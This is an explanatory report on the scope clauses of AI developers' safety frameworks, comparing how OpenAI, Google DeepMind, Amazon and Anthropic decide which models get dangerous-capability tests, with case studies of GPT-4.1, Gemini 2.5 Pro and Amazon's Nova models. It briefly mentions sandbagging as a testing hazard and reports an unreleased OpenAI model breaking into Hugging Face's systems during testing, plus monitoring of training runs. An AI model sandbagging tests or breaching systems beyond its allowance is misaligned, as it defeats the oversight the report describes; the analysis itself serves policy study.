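# Which models a developer safety framework applies to

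## What a scope clause does in a safety framework

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Most deal with AI help in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with large cyberattacks, and with AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and at least nine other companies have published one, under titles such as Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework.

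A developer usually has several models, including large and small ones, updated and specialised versions, and some kept for its own staff. A safety framework therefore needs a scope clause, which sets out which models its promises cover and when. A model that falls within the clause is called a covered model. If a company promises to withhold any dangerous model but its scope clause leaves one out, the promise does not apply to that model, however dangerous it turns out to be.

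### What developers promise

In a typical framework, a developer promises to test its models, safeguard the dangerous ones, hold back those it cannot make safe, and publish an account of these steps.

The testing starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer describes in advance. A common example is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add safeguards to keep that ability from doing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring users, restricting access, or protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft.

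The developer must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats this judgment as a separate threshold for acceptable training or deployment. If the model doesn't meet that threshold, the developer doesn't release it or, under some frameworks, stops training it. Developers usually report a model's tests and limits in a model card, which they publish with the model and which some call a system card.

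METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks it could find in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included deployment safeguards and eleven included security for model weights, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. These counts don't measure how many models each promise covers. Two companies could both be among the nine even if one's promise covers every new model and the other's covers only a model it may never build.

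### Full and preliminary assessment

Developers generally assess a model's capabilities first and its safeguards afterwards, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025). A scope clause mostly governs the capability assessment, because a developer that never tests a model for a dangerous ability won't be prompted to safeguard against it.

A full assessment, which includes all the dangerous-capability tests that a framework prescribes, can be slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two demanding methods. In a "bottleneck" assessment, testers check for a specific skill that experts believe a would-be attacker needs to cause serious harm but lacks, such as practical laboratory skill in the case of a novice. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless version of an attack's steps, some with the model's help and some without, and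 testers compare the results.

A developer uses a preliminary assessment, which takes little work, to decide whether a model should get a full one. The developer usually compares the new model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) with those of a reference model it has already evaluated. If the new model does consistently worse than one the developer judged safe to release without safeguards, the developer can reasonably conclude that the new model is below the thresholds too. The Forum considers this enough for most models below the frontier.

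The reasoning holds only if somebody has assessed the reference model and judged it safe without safeguards, or if the developer gives the new model the same safeguards and shows that the two are about equally capable. Otherwise, the new model may be dangerous even if it is weaker than the reference model.

The comparison also depends on the tests. A benchmark can no longer measure improvement once the best models all score near the top. A low score may also reflect a refusal to answer, or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers address this through elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. They try different prompts, connect the model to tools, and often use a version with weaker refusals and some additional training on the skill being tested. If they do too little elicitation in the preliminary assessment, a capable model may never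 receive the full one.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) credited the idea to work by the researcher Paul Christiano and by ARC Evals, now called METR, and said that the commitments related mainly to future, more powerful Claude models. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea that a developer should specify what level of capability its current protections can handle, and stop when its models pass that level. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

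The restriction to leading models was deliberate from the start. METR wrote its list of components mostly for developers who push the frontier, and offered the rest much simpler guidance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written for the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is also addressed to a very small number of organisations, and notes that responsible capability scaling was not designed for less capable systems. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies that published outlines of their safety policies for that summit: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

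At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to a common set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. On 7 February 2025, officials added more companies to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, according to the news service MLex (2025). METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks has twelve names, all of them among these 20 signatories, so by METR's count the other eight had not published one.

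The commitments closely resemble the sequence above. Signatories agree to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training; set thresholds for intolerable risk; explain how they will keep risks below them; and, in the extreme, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agree to be open with the public about how they do this, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets.

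*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, states near the end that every mention of a model or system refers only to frontier AI. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The phrase comes almost unchanged from the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, which used "today's most advanced models" as the comparison. The Seoul version omits "today's", so the standard appears to move as the best models improve.

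Read strictly, "match or exceed" excludes any model that is somewhat behind the leaders. A company whose best model trails the field would then have no frontier model, and its promise to hold back dangerous models would apply to nothing it makes. On a looser reading, "the most advanced models" are a broad leading group, and many more models would qualify. The text does not settle which reading is right, because it does not specify how to measure capability, when to compare models or who should compare them.

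*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (general models that others can build on) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Unlike the Seoul definition, this one doesn't depend on how a model ranks against its rivals. The two definitions cover roughly the same models as long as only the very best come near a dangerous threshold. Once the leaders have passed that threshold, a model a year behind may also be dangerous, but the Seoul definition, read strictly, no longer includes it. The 2023 definition is difficult to apply because nobody knows for certain what a model could do until someone has tested it, so a developer still needs some rough sign of which models to test.

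### The five parts of a scope clause

Any scope clause can be taken apart with five questions. An imaginary developer might write this:

> Before we first release a new general-purpose model outside the company, we will run our full dangerous-capability tests on it if our chief scientist judges it significantly more capable than every model we have already released.

| Question | Answer in the imaginary clause | Other possible answers |
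|---|---|---|
| Which models does it name? | New general-purpose models | All models; models above a given amount of training compute |
| What does it compare them with? | Every model the company has already released | The best models of any developer; a fixed standard; nothing |
| Which event brings them in? | First release outside the company | Training; internal use; an update |
| Who decides? | The chief scientist | A committee; the board; an outside assessor |
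| What follows? | A full assessment | A preliminary assessment; nothing |

Each answer excludes some models. "General-purpose" leaves out a specialised protein-design tool, although such a tool may matter a good deal for biological risk. "New" may or may not cover derived models, which a developer makes from an existing model by fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) or a later update. The imaginary developer could plausibly call an update "not new" and skip the tests.

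Some developers and legislators instead use training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, to specify which models are covered. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the actual compute by the efficiency gain, so 10²⁵ FLOP used with a method twice as efficient counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

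Whether a model gets the full tests can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the imaginary developer's best released model scores 60 on some broad measure of capability, the best rival model scores 80, and the developer's new model scores 72. The new model is well above the developer's prior best, meaning its own most capable earlier model, so it gets the full tests. It would get none if the clause referred instead to the industry frontier, meaning the capability of the best models from any developer at the time. For a company that leads the field, the two comparisons give the same answer. The words "already released" also matter. A company that releases a model without full tests raises the level of capability at which its next model would need them, which would not happen if the comparison were with the last model it fully assessed.

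The timing of a model's tests determines which dangers they can catch before harm occurs. External deployment means making a model available outside the company, and internal deployment means using it inside. Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguishes risks from actively using a model, including misuse by the company's own staff, from risks of possessing it, such as theft of the weights or escape during internal use. Tests before external deployment can come early enough to prevent misuse by customers, but they come too late for a model that the company has already used internally for months or that a thief has already copied.

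The chief scientist has discretion over what counts as "significantly". The Frontier Model Forum points out that a modest gain matters little when a model is far from any threshold, but even a small gain on a benchmark may matter a lot when the model is close to one. This is a reason to leave room for judgment, but the person judging works for a company that wants to release the model, and outsiders cannot easily check the decision. Some developers therefore set in advance an amount of improvement, or a length of time, after which they will run the deeper tests whatever they think of the model. The Forum also observes that developers may prefer to include too many models, since missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test.

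Under the imaginary clause, the developer promises a full assessment of any model that triggers the clause. It promises nothing for other models, not even a preliminary assessment, though it may well test them anyway. Different promises in one framework can also have different scopes. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised model cards for "significant new models" and used a separate criterion to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities.

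### Three families of scope clause

The clauses that developers have actually written fall into three families, depending on which of the five parts does most of the excluding.

Some developers cover every new frontier model, even one that is only slightly better than an earlier model, or no better. The effect of this rule depends almost entirely on how the developer defines "new" and "frontier", and on whether every covered model gets the full assessment or most get only the preliminary one. The drawback is that developers test some models that were very unlikely to be dangerous.

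Other developers cover a model only if it passes a comparison with their own previous best model or with the industry frontier. This concentrates expensive tests on the models most likely to have new abilities, but it works less well when a model's danger does not match its general capability. For example, the Forum says a model that scores below the frontier on general benchmarks could still warrant thorough assessment if a new modality (a new kind of input or output) makes it more useful for biological laboratory work. Comparison with the industry frontier has another weakness, because the developer has usually not assessed the rival models and does not control their safeguards.

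The remaining developers' frameworks cover only certain releases or uses, so a model's capability may matter less than who gets access to it and for what purpose. This makes some sense, since outsiders need access to a model to misuse it. But under such a clause, a developer can train a very capable model and use it internally without having to assess it until the developer makes the kind of release the clause names.

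## Frameworks that cover every new frontier model

The broadest scope clauses cover every new model that the developer regards as a frontier model, even if it doesn't outperform earlier or competing models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon have each written a clause like this. They attach different promises to it, and each company decides which of its models are frontier models.

### OpenAI's rule

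The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted on 15 April 2025, covers the deployment of a new or updated model if there is a "plausible chance" that it will cross a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks of that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and the evidence that OpenAI's protections work against them.

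The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, and each area has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

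Read alone, OpenAI's rule leaves out some very capable models. Suppose OpenAI has released a model at the High level for biology, with a Safeguards Report, and then builds a slightly better model with the same protections. If the new model has no realistic chance of reaching any other threshold, the existing report already covers the only one it could reach, and the rule doesn't apply. But OpenAI also lists examples of covered deployments, and the first is every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, which would include the new model. The most natural reading is that OpenAI presumes any frontier model it releases might reach a threshold, so it evaluates all of them, and uses the "plausible chance" test mainly to bring in other cases, such as some internal agents and some updates.

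OpenAI runs every covered model through automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations. Staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and they send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out harmful behaviour). A covered model may therefore get only a preliminary assessment. OpenAI's version of this assessment uses fixed scores, while the Frontier Model Forum's uses a reference model.

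OpenAI explained that new reasoning methods let it improve models with less training and therefore release them more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. Tests that are quick to run make it practical to cover many models, but they may miss things. OpenAI tries to compensate by testing at the model's most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software. It treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

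OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models in its scope rule but does not define the term there. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision "in cases of ambiguity", but the question may never reach the group if the team working on a model is confident that it isn't a frontier model.

OpenAI promises to publish its test results for "major deployments", a term it also leaves undefined, so it can test a covered model without publishing anything about it.

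### The GPT-4.1 dispute

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, and the second version of its framework is dated the next day. At first only developers could use the model, through OpenAI's programming interface, and it came without a system card. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, answered that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public which safety tests a company ran. He added that the commitments are voluntary, so each company decides whether and when to publish a card. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller reason when the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May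 2025, writing that the model introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

Heidecke's argument has some force, because a weaker model would probably add little risk if OpenAI had thoroughly assessed o3 and gave GPT-4.1 the same safeguards. But the argument compares GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's own best model. The published rule for external releases doesn't include that comparison, which OpenAI made part of the meaning of "frontier". Outsiders also couldn't have made the comparison on the day GPT-4.1 was released, because o3 came out two days later.

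Because the card was missing, people outside OpenAI could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests for GPT-4.1 or had run them and not published the results. Any clause that depends on an undefined label has this weakness, because nobody outside the company can check how it applied the label, even if it did so in good faith.

### OpenAI's second framework and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI has since published another framework with a different scope, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers frontier models as California's law defines them and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" as the EU's AI Act defines them. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds in this way. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework on 28 May 2026, it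 wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching an unaddressed threshold, including every frontier model released externally | Models that meet the Californian or EU legal definition |
| Who draws the line | OpenAI | Legislators, though OpenAI applies the definition |
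| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Documents | Published results for "major deployments" | A model report for each model in scope, plus details in system cards or other reports at launch |

For a model above the legal threshold, OpenAI can no longer avoid a report by deciding that the model is not at the frontier. If the second framework had existed in April 2025, the argument over GPT-4.1 would have been about whether the model met a legal definition. Outsiders could not have settled that either, since OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but a regulator could in principle ask for the figure. The wider definition of harm also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in version 2,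 and it calls its approach to manipulation in the new document exploratory.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by the end of November 2026, so version 2 is still the current version.

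OpenAI has still changed the scope of its practice through separate announcements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that samples every token (a small unit of text) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires the system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models "at Sol capability and above". Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August, the company has also applied the system whenever Astra runs with access to tools.

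This is also a scope clause, but it differs considerably from the rule in version 2. It applies to models in training, long before release, and uses a named model as the point of comparison. Constantin also reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

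The "plausible chance" test has the same problem. OpenAI has to forecast a model's abilities to decide whether to measure them, and it is most likely to mistakenly leave out models it underestimates. A fixed floor such as Sol's capability requires less forecasting, although somebody still has to judge when a partly trained model has reached it.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. OpenAI had not finished rewriting the framework when it gave Astra the rating. The post has a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities, so OpenAI seems to have specified them outside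 the framework.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, goes further on training. OpenAI argued that developers should have to justify continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run" by producing structured safety documentation first, and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify this. For now the proposal consists of early guidelines, and it also relies on the word "frontier".

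In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* described a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI released it to a small group of vetted customers and rated it under its safety framework, so OpenAI does rate specialised models with few users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, then set out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If the rewritten framework follows these documents, its scope will probably start at training, whereas version 2's mostly starts at release.

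### Google DeepMind's first-deployment rule

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, commits the company to a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The assessment considers whether the model has reached any of the company's capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The framework has separate wording for later versions of the same model.

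Unlike OpenAI under its general rule, Google DeepMind does not first have to ask whether the model might be dangerous, and the new model doesn't have to improve on anything. It remains unclear when a model is "new", when it is a frontier model, and what counts as its first external deployment. A dispute six months before version 3 showed how much the definition of first external deployment can matter.

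Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model so far, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental". She said that Google makes such releases to put a model out in a limited way and collect feedback, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing.

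Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, called it very sparse and said outsiders could not use it to check whether Google was keeping its public commitments. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

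Nobody in this dispute denied that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model. OpenAI had defended the lack of a card by the type of model, whereas Google defended it by the type of release. Google's reason would be good if only a few testers had access, since they could do limited harm and might find problems that the company had missed. It is much weaker for a model that the public can use, because a malicious user gets the same abilities from an experimental release as from a finished one.

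Version 3 seems to make the timing of the assessment clearer, because an experimental public release is an external deployment in any ordinary sense. But the rule concerns the assessment, so it would not by itself have led to an earlier model card.

### Amazon's "new frontier models"

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. At its core, Amazon commits not to deploy frontier models "developed by Amazon" that exceed specified risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. It sets one threshold in each of three areas:

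- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model can give interactive, expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what public research and tools allow.
- **Offensive cyber operations.** The model gives a moderately skilled attacker enough help to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation.
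- **Automated AI research.** The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Amazon commits to evaluating new frontier models during training and before deployment. A "maximal capability evaluation" first tests the limits of what the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the protections are adequate. Amazon describes no quick initial check that could exempt a weaker frontier model from further testing. As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which lets the Safety Advisory Group stop after the automated tests.

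Amazon does not define "frontier model" or "new". It refers to risks that are unique to frontier models "as they scale in size and capability", but that phrase sets no threshold. It also mentions its endorsement of the Seoul commitments, whose definition a reader could use instead. On a strict reading of that definition, though, the framework would cover no models if Amazon's best model were less capable than those of the leading laboratories.

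Amazon evidently does not read its own framework that way, since it has tested two models from its Nova family under it. But the framework does not specify who decides whether a model is in scope. It is more detailed about what happens once a model has exceeded a threshold: the testing team must report to the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders must approve the safeguards and make a "go/no-go decision".

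Amazon's promise to withhold a model applies in fewer cases than its promise to test one. Amazon writes in the overview that a model which meets a threshold "will not be publicly deployed" without appropriate mitigation, and in the governance section that models may not be "publicly released" without safeguards. Elsewhere it says just that it will not "deploy" the model. If "deploy" is short for "publicly deploy", Amazon could use a dangerous model inside the company, or perhaps offer it privately to one customer, without breaking its promise. Under the wider meaning of "deploy", doing either would break it.

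The difference matters most for the threshold on automated AI research. A model that could replace human researchers would be most valuable inside the company that built it, where it could work on the next model. A promise about public release only does little to address that risk. The testing Amazon promises would at least reveal the ability, because it happens during training, but the text does not clearly oblige Amazon to withhold the model from its own staff.

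Amazon also sells other companies' models, including Anthropic's and Meta's, through its cloud business. The framework does not mention them, and the phrase "developed by Amazon" appears to exclude them. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, since the original developer knows the model better and can test it better, and several of these developers have their own frameworks. A second full assessment by every cloud company would be expensive and would mostly repeat the first.

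The case is weaker for a model whose developer has published no framework, because nobody has promised to assess it. Amazon also controls the accounts through which its cloud customers use these models, so it could monitor those customers or refuse them service, whoever trained the model. It may well do some of this under its ordinary customer rules, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

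Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary, so a review need not produce a new text. In January 2026, almost a year after publication, Amazon staff were still describing the same three areas and a biological threshold in nearly the original words, which suggests that little of substance had changed.

### What Amazon tested in Nova Premier

Amazon has so far applied its framework more broadly than the text requires. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) was the company's first report under the framework. Nova Premier was Amazon's most capable model, and customers could also use it as a "teacher" for distillation, so it was a clear case for testing under almost any scope clause. The report concluded that the model was safe for public release, but the evidence is more mixed than that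 conclusion suggests.

For biology and chemistry, Amazon first ran benchmarks on Nova Premier and compared the results with those of Nova Pro, Amazon's previous best model. Nova Premier was only slightly better at recalling hazardous knowledge but clearly better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It answered 48% of questions correctly on ProtocolQA, which tests this skill, compared with 34% for Nova Pro.

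Amazon then commissioned Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, to test Nova Premier with 120 biology prompts. Three experts scored each answer without knowing each other's scores. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely not have answered. The answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

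Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier "routinely" showed an ability that is necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. It also called the analysis limited and exploratory. Amazon therefore had grounds to place the model below the threshold, but not far below it. The study did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues wrote that later evaluations would be more rigorous.

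Content filters interfered with some of Amazon's cyber tests of Nova Premier. The model knew more about security than Nova Pro but solved no more of 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. In one challenge, the model correctly outlined the attack, but the filters blocked it before it could write working attack code. Amazon's security teams also tried to get the model to write malware and find unknown flaws in software, and reported that it refused or that content filters stepped in.

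Those results are evidence about Amazon's safeguards, but poor evidence about the outer limit of the model's abilities, which the framework's first evaluation is supposed to find. A model that was blocked may have been able to finish the task. For this reason, OpenAI's framework calls for a version of the model with almost no refusals. A framework with a broad scope clause can still miss a dangerous model if the company tests the model with its safeguards on.

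For automated AI research, Amazon had the evaluation non-profit METR review the results. Amazon had also consulted METR while writing the framework. The report placed the model within this threshold as well.

### Nova 2.0 Lite and "every release"

The second report tests the scope clause better because its model was a less obvious candidate. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) covers a model that Amazon had made generally available as part of its next series. The name suggests a lighter model, but the report describes it as "frontier-scale" and one of the most capable reasoning models in the series.

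According to both reports, the framework requires that "every release undergo rigorous, domain-specific risk assessments before deployment". The framework itself refers to new frontier models. Taken literally, "every release" would also include small text models, image generators and minor updates. It is unclear how much weight the phrase should carry. The reports come from Amazon's responsible AI team, so they show how the people who run the tests understand their duty, but a line in a technical report doesn't change policy. If Amazon released a small model untested, it could cite the framework in response to critics who quoted the phrase.

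The table's scores for all three models come from the second report. The first five tests cover biology and chemistry, and the last two rows give the share of the 40 security challenges each model solved.

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
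| Errors in lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Errors in lab procedures, open answers (BioLP-Bench) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Security challenges without guidance (Cybench) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Security challenges with guidance (Cybench) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Nova 2.0 Lite was about as good as Nova Premier on biology and somewhat better on chemistry. On the virology test, both scored above the 22.1% average that the report gives for expert virologists with internet access. Krishna and colleagues described the change in security challenges as a 7.5% improvement, but it was 7.5 percentage points. Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 challenges without guidance, while each older model solved one. With guidance, it solved six, while each older model solved three. With so few challenges, some of that difference may be chance.

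Nemesys ran a larger red-teaming exercise this time, with nearly 800 participants, and placed the model below the overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, it found a meaningful improvement in the radiological part, where the model helped with the scientific and technical side of planning an attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on those topics.

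For cyber operations, testers connected the model to Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic networks to attack. The model worked alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and then alongside a human. The testers saw a slight improvement in cloud security tasks, within 10% of the human baseline, and judged that the model did not cross the threshold.

The radiological finding is the best evidence in either report for a broad clause. If the clause had covered only models significantly more capable than the developer's previous best, Amazon would have had to decide whether Nova 2.0 Lite was significantly better than Nova Premier. It was not significantly better on the biology benchmarks, and a company could have stopped testing there. Amazon ran the full set of tests and found a problem that it thought worth fixing. It isn't certain that the ability was new, because the earlier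 Nemesys study covered only biology, and Nova Premier might have given the same help. That is also a reason to test again, since the second study covered a risk that the first had not.

### The Nova models without a report

By January 2026, Amazon seems to have published framework reports on only two models. The first three Nova text models, Micro, Lite and Pro, came out in December 2024, before the framework existed, and have no reports of their own. This somewhat weakens the two published reports, because both use Nova Pro as a baseline.

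Amazon applied its results for Nova 2.0 Lite to Nova Act, its product for automating tasks in a web browser. Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, and Krishna and colleagues described their results as "also indicative" of that version. That may be a fair inference, but the report did not test Nova Act, and an agent that acts on websites can do things that a model answering questions cannot.

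Amazon announced other models in the newer series, including Nova 2 Pro and the multimodal Nova 2 Omni, as previews in December 2025. Amazon's staff promised reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available", so customers with preview access may use a model for months before a report on it is due. Google also used the distinction between previews and general availability to defend its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

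Amazon may have tested a model even if it published no report on it. The framework requires Amazon to test a frontier model before deployment and to publish some information about the tests at launch, but that information can appear in an ordinary service card (Amazon's term for a model card) instead of a long report. The framework requires neither step for models that Amazon does not consider frontier models, and Amazon has not published a list of the Nova models it considers frontier models.

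## Triggers that compare a model with the developer's own earlier models

Amazon promises full tests on every new frontier model, but these take a lot of staff time when a company releases several models a year. Some developers save time by giving each model a preliminary assessment, then a full one only if the model is clearly better than the company's own previous best. Anthropic wrote the most detailed rule of this kind and replaced it in February 2026. Naver and Google DeepMind wrote simpler versions. Microsoft also tests in two steps but seems to use a different comparison.

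These rules exempt models weaker or slightly better than the reference model, which makes sense only if the reference model fell well short of every capability threshold in the last full assessment.

### Anthropic's "notably more capable" test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a test that the company had introduced in October 2024. Anthropic promised to "routinely" run preliminary assessments on new models and, where needed, on existing ones. Staff would compare each model with the last one that had received a full assessment, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive assessment. The model would need a full assessment of its own if it was "notably more capable", which meant at least one of two things:

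- It did better on automated tests in fields relevant to the risks, by an amount equivalent to a rise of at least 4x in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at their discretion. Anthropic wrote that in all other cases "no further testing is necessary".

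Anthropic infers effective compute from test scores. A developer can plot how scores rise as it uses more compute with the same training method. If a new model scores as well as the old method would have with four times the compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold, regardless of how many operations its training used.

Anthropic planned to track this measure during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It would use a weighted mix of datasets on subjects such as coding and science. Anthropic called the measure an open research question and said it might switch to a different measure.

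Since the definition refers to pretrained models, Anthropic relied mostly on the six-month rule to cover improvements from later training, better prompts and added software. It had no way to measure these improvements, so it counted them in calendar time, and a month counted the same whether its methods had improved slightly or greatly. This was a weakness in 2025, when developers were getting large gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. If Anthropic had made such a gain two months after a full assessment, neither automatic rule would clearly have applied, and the decision would have fallen to the officer.

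The officer could add tests but had no explicit power to waive a full assessment that the automatic rules required. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model needed better protection against theft than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would pause the training of any other model that reached 1x, meaning it was as capable as the first.

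### What the full assessment had to establish

In a full assessment, Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. It had to map the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to use a version without safety training and give it the sort of help a realistic attacker would have. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next full assessment.

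A two-step design depends heavily on the forecast. If Anthropic skips the full tests for several models in a row, it relies on the last assessed model having been far enough below the thresholds that the later models stay below them despite their combined improvements.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wanted tests that would give warning while a model was still 6x in effective compute below the next danger level, and it planned to test again after a 4x increase. A model that barely passed would then still have a 1.5x margin at the next test. However, Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. In October 2024 it dropped the buffer but kept the 4x trigger, which from then on relied on informal forecasts.

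### The case for testing less often

Anthropic wrote that it should ideally finish a full assessment and the resulting decision within about a month of a model becoming "notably more capable". If full assessments were due every three months, as they were at first, the people responsible would spend about a third of the year on them. At six-month intervals, they would spend about a sixth.

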